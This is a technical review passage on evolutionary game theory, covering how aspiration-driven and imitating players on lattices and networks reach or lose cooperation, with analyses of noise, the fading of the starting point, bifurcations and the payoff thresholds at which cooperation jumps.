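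Earlier lattice models with different payoffs also showed sharp steps. Fort and Viola, in *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, set P = −R and S = −T, fixed the aspiration at 0, and varied T/R on a 100 × 100 lattice of players who revised synchronously. With four neighbours, the final fraction of cooperators was 0.485 for every ratio below 3 and 0.280 for every ratio above it. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3R − T in total, and a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns T − 3R. When T rises past 3R, those cooperators become dissatisfied and those defectors become satisfied, and both changes reduce cooperation. With eight neighbours, the fraction took four values, 0.563, 0.436, 0.366 and 0.320, with steps at ratios of 5/3, 3 and 7.

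*Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma in one-dimensional cellular automata* (Pereira and Martinez, 2009) derives a general formula for these steps. A defector with j cooperating neighbours out of k breaks even when T/R = (k − j)/j, and the same ratios apply to cooperators in reverse order. The formula depends only on numbers of neighbours, so the same steps occur on a line and on a square lattice if each player has equally many neighbours. Simulations of 1,000 players in a line showed abrupt changes at the predicted ratios and little variation between runs.

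They also found that initial cooperator fractions of ρ0 and 1 − ρ0 lead to the same final fraction, which follows from their payoffs. If every player swaps cooperation and defection, every payoff changes sign, so satisfied players become dissatisfied and vice versa. A player who would have kept cooperating is now a dissatisfied defector and switches to cooperation. Apart from players who earn exactly 0, the two populations are identical after one round. The symmetry holds only at this aspiration and with these payoffs. In the example game, initial fractions of 0.1 and 0.9 usually lead to quite different results.

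### Consensus and its neighbours

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues sort the long-run behaviour on networks into the consensus states, full satisfaction, full dissatisfaction and partial satisfaction.

Full cooperation is absorbing if R ≥ m, on any network. To attract nearby arrangements it must also recover from a single defector, which requires two things. The defector has to be dissatisfied although all its neighbours cooperate, so T must be below m. And its neighbours must remain satisfied with one defector among them. For a neighbour of degree k this means

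(k − 1)R + S ≥ km,

which is hardest to meet for the player with the fewest neighbours, because one defector is a larger share of a small neighbourhood. The smallest degree in the network therefore decides.

As in a well-mixed population, no prisoner's dilemma meets the first requirement if m is at most R. This is true on any network, because a lone defector among cooperators earns T per neighbour whatever its degree.

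The smallest degree does matter in the Stag Hunt with T = 0.5 and the other payoffs unchanged. In a well-mixed population, full cooperation attracts nearby states when m is between 0.5 and 1. The condition above holds only up to m = 0.625 on a lattice with four neighbours, and only up to 0.25 for a player with two neighbours, so no aspiration is suitable in that case. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one simulation on a scale-free network of 100 players that started with a single defector, ρ fell and then rose to full cooperation even though the condition did not hold.

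In the example game, full defection recovers from a lone cooperator if m is above −0.5 and at most 0, the same range as in the well-mixed population. On a network, however, it may not recover from a slightly larger group of cooperators. At m = −0.3, two neighbouring cooperators with four neighbours each satisfy one another and keep cooperating, as does a two-by-two square of cooperators on a lattice at m = −0.05. In a large well-mixed population, groups this small would vanish at either aspiration.

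A network can also remove an attracting state. In the coordination game of the previous section (R = P = 1, S = T = −2, m = 0), a well-mixed population that starts with between one third and two thirds cooperators moves to one half, because no player is satisfied in that range. On a lattice with four neighbours, a cooperator needs at least three cooperating neighbours to be satisfied, and a defector can have at most one. Players therefore adopt the majority strategy among their neighbours, except those with two neighbours of each kind, who keep switching. At ρ = 0.5 these are 38% of the players, compared with all players in a well-mixed population. In simulations with a very small irrationality of 0.02, populations on lattices and scale-free networks reached nearly full defection from most starts below one half and nearly full cooperation from most starts above it.

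### Everybody satisfied, nobody satisfied

If every player is satisfied, no player switches under either kind of updating. In the example game on a regular network, each cooperator loses 0.5 per link and gives its neighbour 1.5, so the average payoff per neighbour across the population is ρ. All players can therefore be satisfied, each earning at least m, only if ρ is at least m.

Because payoffs take only discrete values, the true lower limit on the cooperator fraction ρ is usually higher. At m = 0.1 with four neighbours, a satisfied cooperator has at most two defecting neighbours, and a satisfied defector has at least one cooperating neighbour. There are therefore at least N(1 − ρ) and at most 2Nρ links between cooperators and defectors, so ρ cannot be below 1/3. A lattice reaches this limit with rows of cooperators separated by two rows of defectors. The same argument gives a minimum of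 1/2 for m between 0.25 and 0.375, and of 2/3 for m between 0.375 and 0.625. For m between 0.625 and 1, a satisfied cooperator needs four cooperating neighbours, and the whole population is satisfied only if everybody cooperates.

The limit need not hold on a network with unequal degrees. A cooperator with many poorly connected neighbours raises their average payoffs a lot, so fewer cooperators may be enough to satisfy everyone.

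In other games, players may be satisfied because their neighbours differ from them. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues simulated such a game on a lattice of 100 players, with σ = τ = 3 and both R and P below the aspiration. To be satisfied, a cooperator needs at least one defecting neighbour, and a defector needs at least one cooperating neighbour. The simulation started with 10% cooperators. Defectors with no cooperating neighbour switched until every player had a neighbour of the other kind, and the population froze at ρ = 0.36. A well-mixed population would have stopped at 0.25, where the defectors as a whole become satisfied. The lattice needs more cooperators because each defector must have one among its own neighbours.

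In the example game, a defector with only cooperating neighbours earns 1.5, so all players are dissatisfied in every arrangement only if m > 1.5. When m is above 1.5, asynchronous updating makes all arrangements of cooperators and defectors equally likely in the long run. Most contain about as many cooperators as defectors, so ρ stays near one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for 500 players.

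Under synchronous updating, the population again alternates between its starting arrangement and the one in which every player has the opposite strategy. The standard deviation of ρ over time is therefore 0.4 when ρ0 = 0.1 and zero when ρ0 = 0.5. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues use these fluctuations to distinguish satisfied from partly satisfied populations. At ρ0 = 0.5 and high aspirations, however, ρ stays constant even though every player changes strategy at every step.

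Partial satisfaction lies between these extremes. Either a group of players stays satisfied while others beside it keep switching, or all players switch from time to time. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues did not see permanently satisfied groups of this kind in their simulations, which they attribute to the special structure such groups require. In the example game at m = 0.1, though, the two-by-two squares described earlier form such groups, and a player among satisfied defectors can keep switching beside them.

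For m above 1.125, only defectors with four cooperating neighbours are satisfied, and one of those neighbours may soon defect. If neighbours' strategies were independent, ρ would settle at about 0.486, slightly below the half-and-half state of the well-mixed population, because 6% of defectors would be satisfied at any moment.

### Revising together or one at a time

Synchronous and asynchronous updating lead to the same final arrangement up to m = 0, but they differ once defectors can be dissatisfied too. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found that at intermediate aspirations synchronous updating sometimes produced much more cooperation than asynchronous updating, on both random regular and scale-free networks, even from an initial ρ of 0.1. With asynchronous updating, ρ first fell as the aspiration rose, then increased towards one half.

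The first round shows how this can happen. At m = 0.5 with four neighbours, a defector needs at least two cooperating neighbours to keep defecting. In a population with 10% cooperators, 95% of the defectors have fewer than two. If they all switch at once, ρ jumps from 0.1 to about 0.85. In a well-mixed population, ρ jumps to 0.9 and stays there. On the network, some new cooperators still have fewer than three cooperating neighbours and switch back, so ρ may change again. But if the population does come to rest, at least two thirds of it must be cooperating, by the count of links above.

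With asynchronous updating, cooperation does not jump. A few defectors switch, which gives their neighbours more cooperators around them. A defector with two cooperating neighbours no longer switches, while the cooperators beside it still need three. High cooperation is still an absorbing state, but everyone can be satisfied only if the random order of revisions happens to bring the population to two thirds cooperators, which is very unlikely with hundreds of players.

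Synchronous updating does not guarantee high cooperation, either. For m between 0.375 and 0.625 on a four-neighbour lattice, players in the example game respond exactly like those of Fort and Viola at ratios below 3. Cooperators keep cooperating if at least three neighbours cooperate, and defectors keep defecting if at least two do. On Fort and Viola's lattice of 10,000 players, cooperation settled at 0.485 while players kept changing their actions. Size may explain part of the difference, since a network of 500 players can reach a state in which everyone is satisfied much sooner than a lattice of 10,000. The number of neighbours also matters, as Fort and Viola obtained cooperation of about 0.8 when each player had 12 neighbours and T/R was below 7/5.

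Synchronous updating also makes the process deterministic at θ = 0, so a given starting arrangement always evolves in the same way. With asynchronous updating, two runs from the same arrangement can end in different absorbing states, because players revise in random order.

### When choices are almost random

The effect of the network on rational players contrasts with earlier results for very irrational ones. Those results concern weak selection, where θ is so large that payoffs only slightly change a player's chance of switching. A strategy is favoured if it makes up more than half of the population on average. Theorists first showed that, for aspiration-driven players under weak selection, the favoured strategy is the same on every regular network as in a well-mixed population.

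Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, extended this to all networks, including ones with unequal degrees and links of unequal weight. Players may have different aspirations and respond to them in different ways. Cooperation is favoured if

R + S > T + P,

and defection is favoured if the inequality points the other way. In a prisoner's dilemma it always does, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. The authors checked the condition in simulations of 1,000 players on random, regular and scale-free networks with six neighbours on average. With S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, cooperators became the majority when R passed 6, as predicted, on all three kinds of network.

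When players choose almost at random, each neighbour cooperates with a probability of about one half, whatever the player itself does and however many neighbours it has. In the example game, a cooperator then expects a payoff of about 0.25 per neighbour and a defector about 0.75. Cooperators are therefore slightly more likely to switch strategies on any network, which leaves them in a slight minority. Zhou and colleagues found that cooperation can instead prevail in a prisoner's dilemma if players aspire to higher payoffs when they defect than when they cooperate.

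Each step of this argument fails at θ = 0. Cooperators who support each other keep cooperating and the others switch, so a player's strategy soon depends on those of its neighbours. Switching also depends on how many players fall below the aspiration, rather than on the average payoff. At m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 the average cooperator earns 0.25 on every regular network, but 50% of cooperators are dissatisfied with three neighbours, 31% with four and about 2% with a hundred. Finally, the theorem compares long-run averages, which are the same from every start when θ is positive. For rational players these averages can depend on the start, and a population that starts with 90% cooperators at a low aspiration can keep almost all of them.

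## Irrational choice and the fading of the starting point

Most of the results so far for aspiration-driven players assume θ = 0, where a satisfied player never switches. When θ is above 0, every player switches occasionally, so the influence of any starting point eventually fades. In some cases it lasts longer than any simulation can run, and a small change in θ can shorten that time from a billion rounds to ten, where a round is the time in which each player gets one chance to revise on average.

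### What θ does to the force

A satisfied player now switches with a probability between 0 and one half, and a dissatisfied one with a probability between one half and 1. Let sC and sD be the scaled surpluses of cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population. The force on the cooperator fraction is then

F(ρ) = (1 − ρ) / (1 + exp(sD/θ)) − ρ / (1 + exp(sC/θ)).

In the example game at m = 0.4, sC = (ρ − 0.6)/0.6 and sD = (1.5ρ − 0.4)/1.1. Both denominators are finite, so both flows continue at every mixed ρ and no state is absorbing. The jumps in the force at θ = 0 become slopes that steepen as θ decreases.

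Full defection and full cooperation also stop being resting points. At ρ = 0 there are no cooperators to lose and an occasional defector switches, so F is positive. At ρ = 1 it is negative for the mirror-image reason. A continuous force that starts positive and ends negative must cross zero on the way down, so there is always at least one attracting state. In the example game this state develops out of the discontinuous state at 2m/3. For m = 0.4 it moves from 0.267 at θ = 0 to 0.274 at θ = 0.02 and 0.293 at θ = 0.1. Solving F = 0 for other aspirations gives the levels at which the population eventually settles:

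| Aspiration m | θ = 0.02 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

For very large θ, every player switches with probability one half, so F = (1 − 2ρ)/2 and ρ tends to one half. A population in which nobody is satisfied tends to the same value at θ = 0, but its players switch at every opportunity instead of at half of them on average.

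The approach to one half is slow in θ. To first order the switching probability is 1/2 − s/(4θ), which gives

ρ ≈ 1/2 − (sD − sC)/(8θ),

with both surpluses taken at ρ = 1/2. Lim and Wittek obtained this for the benefit-cost game with b = 1 and payoffs that they did not divide by M. The difference in surplus is then simply the cost c, so the result is 1/2 − c/(8θ) and the aspiration drops out. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* reports the same independence for finite populations, where the number of cooperators follows a binomial distribution around one half in the limit of very large θ.

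Dividing by M makes the estimate depend on the aspiration again, because M differs between cooperators and defectors. At m = 0.4 the estimate is 1/2 − 0.061/θ, or 0.38 at θ = 0.5, close to the exact value. At m = −0.6 it is 1/2 − 0.014/θ. When the aspiration is far below every payoff, all scaled surpluses are close to 1, so cooperators and defectors switch about equally often. This is why the values in the last column of the table are high at both ends.

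### The lifetime of a high start

At θ = 0, the starting point ρ0 = 0.9 with m = 0.4 persists indefinitely. A cooperator there earns 0.85 per partner, which is 0.45 above m, and dividing by M = 0.9 gives a scaled surplus of 0.5. When θ > 0, the cooperator switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5/θ)) at each opportunity, so its mean waiting time is 1 + exp(0.5/θ) rounds.

Cooperation in the population as a whole declines faster than this, because each cooperator that switches lowers the payoff of those who remain. A fall in ρ of only 0.6θ makes the remaining cooperators e times as likely to switch. Integrating the force shows that, for small θ, ρ takes a time of about (0.6θ/ρ0) exp(0.5/θ) to fall from 0.9 to 0.6, where cooperators become dissatisfied on average.

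| θ | Mean wait of one cooperator (rounds) | Time for ρ to fall from 0.9 to 0.6 (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 760 |
| 0.02 | 7 × 10^10 | 10^9 |

Setting the waiting time equal to the length t of an observation gives a rough rule: the population has lost its memory of the start within t rounds once

θ > surplus / ln t.

For a surplus of 0.5, the critical θ is 0.094 for 200 rounds and 0.043 for 100,000 rounds. Because departures speed up further departures, the true values are lower, about 0.059 and 0.033. The exact constant matters less than the logarithmic dependence on the number of rounds. Simulating 500 times as long lowers the critical θ only by about half, so a longer simulation helps little when θ is small.

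The fall is also uneven. At θ = 0.05 the population stays above ρ = 0.85 for about 600 of its 760 rounds, then loses the rest of its surplus cooperators in the last 150. Anyone who stopped at round 500 would see a nearly level curve and might mistake ρ = 0.9 for a second attracting state.

The sign of F rules this out. In the example game, defectors have a larger scaled surplus than cooperators at every mixed ρ, whatever the aspiration, so each cooperator is more likely to switch than each defector. Above ρ = 1/2 there are also more cooperators than defectors, so F is negative and no attracting state can lie there. At m = 0.4, F stays negative all the way down to the low state, which is its only zero. At θ = 0.1, F is −0.006 at ρ = 0.9, −0.11 at 0.7 and −0.40 at 0.5. At θ = 0.02 it is about −10^−11 at ρ = 0.9, still not zero. The high state is therefore a slow drift, and a population that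 loses some cooperators to a shock continues the same drift from a lower ρ.

### After 200 rounds and after 100,000

In their paper on well-mixed populations, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues also examined the example game at θ = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, from the same three starts as at θ = 0 and over a range of aspirations. They reported the outcome after 200 rounds, chosen because it is comparable to the length of experiments with people, and after about 100,000 rounds. The curves for 200 rounds come from the equation dρ/dt = F, which describes an infinite population, while the points for about 100,000 rounds come from simulations of 10,000 players.

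At θ = 0.02, the curves after 200 rounds resemble those for θ = 0, with a cooperation level that depends on the starting point and drops abruptly as the aspiration rises. After longer times, the authors report, the population escapes to a lower level that does not depend on the starting point and rises with the aspiration. They conclude from this that aspiration promotes cooperation among mainly rational players.

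The escape cannot have happened at every aspiration, though. At m = 0.4 and ρ0 = 0.9 there are 9,000 cooperators, each with a mean wait of 7 × 10^10 rounds, so the chance that even one of them switches within 100,000 rounds is about 1%. The formula for the time of the fall shows how far the drops move. The table gives the highest aspiration at which a start still persists:

| Start ρ0 | θ = 0 | θ = 0.02, 200 rounds | θ = 0.02, 100,000 rounds |
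|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

So the low level at θ = 0.02 is independent of the starting point only for aspirations above about 0.53, or for runs far longer than 100,000 rounds. An observer would see the abrupt drops at θ = 0.02, but they occur at the aspiration where the lifetime equals the length of the run. They therefore shift when the run gets longer, whereas a transition between attracting states would not.

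At θ = 0.1, the effect of most starting points disappears within 200 rounds. It lasts longer at low aspirations, where players' payoffs are far above their aspirations. At m = −0.6, for example, the effect of a start of 0.9 lasts for roughly 1,000 rounds. At θ = 0.5, the starting point makes no difference after a few rounds. At both values of θ, cooperation first falls and then rises as the aspiration increases, as the last two columns of the table of eventual levels show. The claim that aspiration promotes cooperation therefore holds only when choice is mainly rational.

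The same contrast appears across other games, when σ and τ, the two ratios that summarise payoffs and aspiration, vary. At θ = 0.02, starts of 0.1 and 0.9 led to different outcomes over large regions of σ and τ, but at θ = 0.5 they led to the same outcome everywhere, mostly close to one half.

### Attracting states that vanish

Some games do have several attracting states at positive θ, and in those games randomness removes them abruptly. The clearest example is the coordination game with σ = τ = −2 (R = P = 1, S = T = −2, m = 0). At θ = 0, its population ends in full defection, half cooperation or full cooperation, depending on where it starts. In this game, sC = (3ρ − 2)/2 and sD = (1 − 3ρ)/2.

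A small θ moves the two outer states slightly inwards and creates two unstable states near 1/3 and 2/3. F is zero at these unstable states, but on either side it pushes the population away from them, so they separate the starting points that lead to different attracting states. As θ rises, each outer state and its neighbouring unstable state move closer together. Solving F = 0 gives these positions for the lower pair; the upper pair is its mirror image around one half.

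| θ | Attracting state | Unstable state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.18 | none | none |

They meet at ρ ≈ 0.18 when θ is just below 0.18, and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation because the dip in F that produced them no longer reaches zero. A population that had stayed near defection then moves to ρ = 1/2, the only attracting state left. Just past the merger this move is slow, because F is positive but very small near ρ = 0.18. At θ = 0.18, the population needs about 60 rounds to get past this point.

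Aguilar-Janita and colleagues confirmed the jump in simulations. They call the transition hybrid because the outer state moves continuously towards one half before it disappears and ρ jumps. For large populations, the jump occurs at a value of θ that does not depend on how long the simulation runs, unlike the drops in the prisoner's dilemma. Such a merger cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma at m = 0.4, because there is no unstable state for the attracting state to merge with.

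### One steady state on a network, and how to reach it

When θ is above 0 on a finite network, players can move from any arrangement of strategies to any other. This can happen in a single round with synchronous updating, because each player may switch or stay, but it takes several rounds with asynchronous updating. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations* (2018) draws the standard conclusion that, in the long run, each arrangement occurs with a fixed, positive probability, whatever the start. Foster and colleagues note that imitation needs mutation to have this property, but the aspiration rule does not.

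In their 2025 paper on networks, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues state that the system has a single steady state for θ above 0, although synchronous and asynchronous updating may lead to different ones. This is compatible with the three attracting states of the coordination game, because the single steady state is a probability distribution over arrangements and can have several peaks. In a finite population, ρ eventually moves by chance from one peak to another, and the distribution gives the share of time ρ spends near each. In an infinite well-mixed population, ρ never moves between peaks, so each peak is a separate attracting state.

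How long a passage takes depends strongly on the network. In simulations of the coordination game with 100 players on a square lattice and on scale-free networks with four neighbours on average, populations at θ = 0.02 stayed near the first consensus they reached. At θ = 0.1 they kept moving between near-defection and near-cooperation, so the average of ρ over a run did not match any typical state of the population. A well-mixed population of 100 would need more than a billion rounds at θ = 0.1 to leave near-defection.

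The difference comes from the neighbours' payoffs. In the well-mixed population, a single cooperator among defectors hardly changes anyone's payoff, and each defector's probability of switching stays at 0.7%. On the lattice, the cooperator's four neighbours each lose three quarters of their payoff, and their probability of switching rises to 22%. For a defector with two cooperating neighbours, the probability is 92%, so one irrational choice can start a local cascade.

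The same sensitivity lowers the value of θ at which the outer states disappear. On scale-free networks with an average degree of four, populations that started in full defection or full cooperation stayed close to their starting state up to θ ≈ 0.1, then jumped to one-half cooperation. With an average degree of ten, the jump came at a higher θ, closer to the well-mixed value of 0.18. These transitions are abrupt on the scale of a simulation, but they are not strictly sharp, because the populations are small and the steady distribution of a finite population changes smoothly with θ.

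According to the paper, structured interactions should also slow the forgetting of the starting point, which seems to conflict with this result. Both effects can occur in one network, because players no longer all have the same surplus. In the example game with m = 0.4, θ = 0.05, four neighbours per player and ρ0 = 0.9, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours has a surplus of 0.67 and waits about 600,000 rounds before defecting, compared with 22,000 in the well-mixed population. A cooperator with one defecting neighbour has a surplus of 0.25 and waits only 150. About 29% of the cooperators start with one defecting neighbour, and whenever one of them defects, its neighbours' surpluses shrink too. Clusters of cooperators therefore erode from their borders, while their interiors last for a long time. Which effect is stronger depends on the payoffs and the network, and the paper leaves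 a systematic study of the relaxation time to future work.

### More randomness, less cooperation, then more

Cooperation can fall before rising towards one half as θ grows. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues ran the example game for 5,000 rounds on random regular networks of 500 players with four neighbours each, using synchronous updating and ρ0 = 0.1. At m = −0.57, the cooperator fraction first fell below 0.1 as θ increased and then rose towards one half.

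The dip occurs because some players switch much sooner than others. All players are satisfied at this aspiration, but a cooperator without cooperating neighbours earns −0.5 and is only just satisfied. At θ = 0.02 it switches after about 10 rounds on average, whereas a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour waits more than a million rounds and a defector among defectors nearly a million. Within 5,000 rounds, nearly all isolated cooperators therefore defect and almost no one else switches, so ρ falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. At θ = 0.1 a defector among defectors switches after about 17 rounds, so new cooperators keep appearing and ρ recovers.

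The left side of this dip depends on the length of the run. At a much smaller θ, even the isolated cooperators would outlast 5,000 rounds and ρ would stay at 0.1. In a longer run, the fall would begin at a smaller θ. According to the paper, the values from these runs are not steady-state values. In the well-mixed population at m = −0.6, the eventual level only rises with θ, from nearly 0 at θ = 0.02 to 0.14 at θ = 0.1 and 0.45 at θ = 0.5.

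Cooperation also peaked when they fixed τ = 2, with R above the aspiration and P below it, and varied σ on networks of 100 players that started with 10% cooperators. It was highest at a moderate θ of 0.1, well above the level in the well-mixed population, and a larger θ flattened the peak and shifted it to higher σ. This sweep includes the example game at m = 0.5, where σ = −2. But with that game's other payoffs fixed, S exceeds P when σ is above −1, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Near m = 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also peaked at intermediate θ for some aspirations. At higher aspirations, dissatisfaction and randomness both push ρ towards one half, and the peaks disappear.

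## Copying neighbours: why cooperation jumps at particular payoff values

Under the aspiration rule, cooperation jumps where a possible payoff equals the aspiration. Players who copy their neighbours instead compare two payoffs, both of which depend on who cooperates nearby. At θ = 0 only the order of these payoffs matters, so cooperation can jump only at payoff values where a cooperator and a defector whose payoffs are compared earn exactly the same.

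### The equal-payoff condition

In the model of Khalil and colleagues, a random player looks at one random neighbour. At θ = 0 it copies a neighbour who earned more, ignores one who earned less and tosses a coin if they tie. Copying someone with the same strategy changes nothing, so only links between a cooperator and a defector count. Let the cooperator have k neighbours, of whom i cooperate, and let the defector have k′ neighbours, of whom j cooperate. Their payoffs are equal when

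iR + (k − i)S = jT + (k′ − j)P.

Since the two are linked, i is at most k − 1 and j is at least 1.

If T rises without passing a solution of this equation, each comparison between a cooperator and a defector has the same winner as before, in every possible arrangement. Simulations at the old and new T with the same start and the same random draws then pass through the same states. The final cooperator fraction can therefore change only at a solution. This holds for populations of any size, whereas many phase transitions in physics are sharp only in infinitely large systems.

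Take a network where every player has three neighbours, with R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.4. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns 1.4i − 1.2, and a defector with j earns jT. Setting these equal gives the following values of T:

| Cooperator's cooperating neighbours | Defector has 1 | Defector has 2 | Defector has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

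The game is a prisoner's dilemma only for T above 1, and in that range cooperation can jump only at T = 1.6. A defector next to a cooperator earns at least T, while a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1.6. When T is above 1.6, the defector therefore always earns more, and any mixed population ends in full defection. When T is below 1.6, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours can convert a defector with only one, so some cooperation can survive.

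The table does not include T = 1, although this value separates the Stag Hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome on this network is the same at T = 0.9 and T = 1.1 because imitators do not respond to the change in the best reply.

The same thing happens in a public goods game. Players on a square lattice contribute to overlapping groups of five, and each group's contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally. If each cooperator contributes 1 per group, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4r. It would earn more by cooperating, 5r − 5, once r exceeds 5. But its neighbours earn only 4.6r − 5, so it has no higher-earning neighbour to copy until r exceeds 25/3, about 8.3. In the simulations in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023), cooperation stayed incomplete up to that value.

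Khalil and colleagues tested their condition on random regular networks of 1,000 players with three neighbours each, half of them cooperating at the start. They varied T at S = −0.4, 0 and 0.4 and averaged at least 100 runs per setting. Every jump occurred at a solution of the equation. At S = −0.4, the large changes occurred in the Stag Hunt, and only a few cooperators remained once T exceeded 1. At S = 0.4 and T > 1, the game is a Snowdrift game, in which T > R > S > P and the best reply is the opposite of what the partner does. The solutions above T = 1 are 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. As T increased, full cooperation was replaced by a changing mixture of both strategies, and then by very few cooperators.

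### Square lattices and copying the best earner

In the weak game, where R = 1 and S = P = 0, the condition reduces to T = i/j. On a square lattice with four neighbours, i is at most 3, so the solutions above 1 are 3/2, 2 and 3. Only 3/2 lies strictly between 1 and 2, the range that most studies cover. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while each defector has one cooperating neighbour and earns T. Where the border bends, a defector can touch two cooperators and earn 2T, which exceeds 3 when T is above 3/2.

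If players copy the best earner in their neighbourhood, another threshold appears at T = 4/3. Each player compares the payoffs of all its neighbours, so a cooperator and a defector can compete through a shared neighbour without being linked to each other. The cooperator can then have four cooperating neighbours, and it earns the same as a defector with three when T = 4/3. A cooperator on the border that has both as neighbours keeps cooperating below 4/3, because the other cooperator earned more, and copies the defector above 4/3.

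In simulations, the outcome changes at both values. Vainstein and Arenzon, in *Disordered Environments in Spatial Games*, report that cooperators dominate for T between 1 and 4/3, that the two strategies coexist between 4/3 and 3/2, and that defectors dominate above 3/2. In the middle range, many players keep changing strategy.

Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, extended the analysis to other values of S, with R = 1 and P = 0. The tie at 4/3 does not depend on S, because the sheltered cooperator has no defecting neighbours. The other tie, between a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and a defector with two, moves to T = (3 + S)/2. A negative S, as in the full prisoner's dilemma, narrows the range between the two ties, and the range closes at S = −1/3. Aydogmus ran pairs of lattices that initially differed in a few players and recorded whether they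 became identical again. Between the two ties they never did, and both limits were the same whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the players cooperated at first. The test measures sensitivity to small changes, not the level of cooperation, but in the weak game the limits coincide with those of the coexistence range.

With eight neighbours there are more candidate values of T. For players who copy the best earner in the weak game, they are all the fractions i/j with i and j up to 8. Two consecutive candidates, 8/5 and 5/3, account for the collapse that Segovia-Martin found on the eight-neighbour lattice, where cooperation dropped just above T = 1.60 and again between 1.66 and 1.67.

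The tie at T = 5/3 is between a cooperator on the side of a square block and the defector opposite. In an isolated three-by-three block, the cooperator in the middle of a side has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3T. Below 5/3 the block grows. Segovia-Martin describes its speed of growth as 5 − 3T, which falls to zero as T approaches 5/3. But players who always copy the best earner respond only to the sign of this difference, so runs from the same start at T = 1.61 and T = 1.66 are identical. This agrees with the simulated fraction of cooperators, which stays at about 0.21 between the two drops.

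When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block neither grows nor shrinks. Its centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, more than the best defector, so the cooperators around it copy the centre. Such a block survives only if no other cooperators nearby raise the payoffs of the defectors at its edges, and blocks are rarely this isolated in a random start. Cooperation can therefore remain rare even when an isolated cluster could withstand defectors.

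On a random regular network with eight neighbours, Segovia-Martin found an earlier and apparently gradual decline. The cooperator fraction was about 0.92 up to T = 1.10, 0.64 at 1.15, 0.19 at 1.45 and near 0.001 from 1.55 to 1.95. Up to T = 3/2, the candidate points for jumps are 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5 and 3/2. Most of the simulated values of T were 0.05 apart, which is too coarse to show separate jumps at these points, so the decline may be a series of steps. The smallest candidate, 8/7 ≈ 1.14, lies between 1.10 and 1.15, where the first drop appeared.

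### Which candidates produce a jump

Networks with unequal degrees have many more candidates. Zhuk and colleagues studied them in the benefit-cost game with c = 1, which is a prisoner's dilemma for every b above 1. Their players compare average payoffs per neighbour. A cooperator earns bi/k − 1 and a defector earns bj/k′, so they tie when

b = 1 / (i/k − j/k′).

If both have the same degree k, this is k/(i − j), and the largest candidate is k. This value also appears in a known rule, which Zhuk and colleagues cite, that selection favours cooperation on networks when the benefit divided by the cost exceeds the average number of neighbours.

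The simulations had 600 players who copied their best-earning neighbour with a little noise, and half of the initial choices were cooperative. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 2,500 rounds and 100 networks. In one set of networks, every player had five neighbours. In another, half had three and half had five, and in a third, equal groups had two, three and five. The largest degree was always five, but each added degree produced new candidate payoff values for a jump. All the substantial changes in cooperation occurred at candidate values, though many candidates had no visible effect.

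In most of these runs, a player could cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others. This adds candidate values, because a player's costs also vary. For players with five neighbours, Zhuk and colleagues' formulas give nine candidates above 1 instead of four. Zhuk and colleagues also ran the usual version, where a player treats all its neighbours alike. On the networks with degrees three and five, cooperation changed most at b = 3, 3.75 and 5 in both versions.

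When b passes a candidate, the winner changes at once in every pair that ties there, so the number of these pairs helps to explain the size of the step. The next table lists the eight candidates at which two linked players can tie in networks with degrees three and five where each player has a single strategy. Players who are not linked but share a neighbour can also tie at 1.25 and 1.5. The last column gives the share of links between cooperators and defectors that would tie if half of the players, chosen at random, cooperated.

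| b | Example: cooperator's cooperating neighbours | Example: defector's cooperating neighbours | Links that tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.2% |
| 2.14 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.7% |
| 2.5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.9% |
| 3.75 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4.3% |
| 7.5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1.5% |
| 15 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 4.4% |

The counts at 3.75 and 5 are among the highest. But a major change occurred at 3 and not at 2.5, although slightly more links tie at 2.5. The counts describe a random arrangement, which copying makes non-random after a few rounds, so a high count can indicate only that a large step is likely, not certain.

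Zhuk and colleagues used a simpler count, the multiplicity of a candidate, which adds up the combinations of neighbours that give the same b, weighted by how common their degrees are. They applied it to Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks with an average degree of four, which have a great many candidates. Only a few values had high multiplicity, and the steps in cooperation occurred at these values. The steps were more distinct on the Erdős–Rényi networks, where cooperation was also higher.

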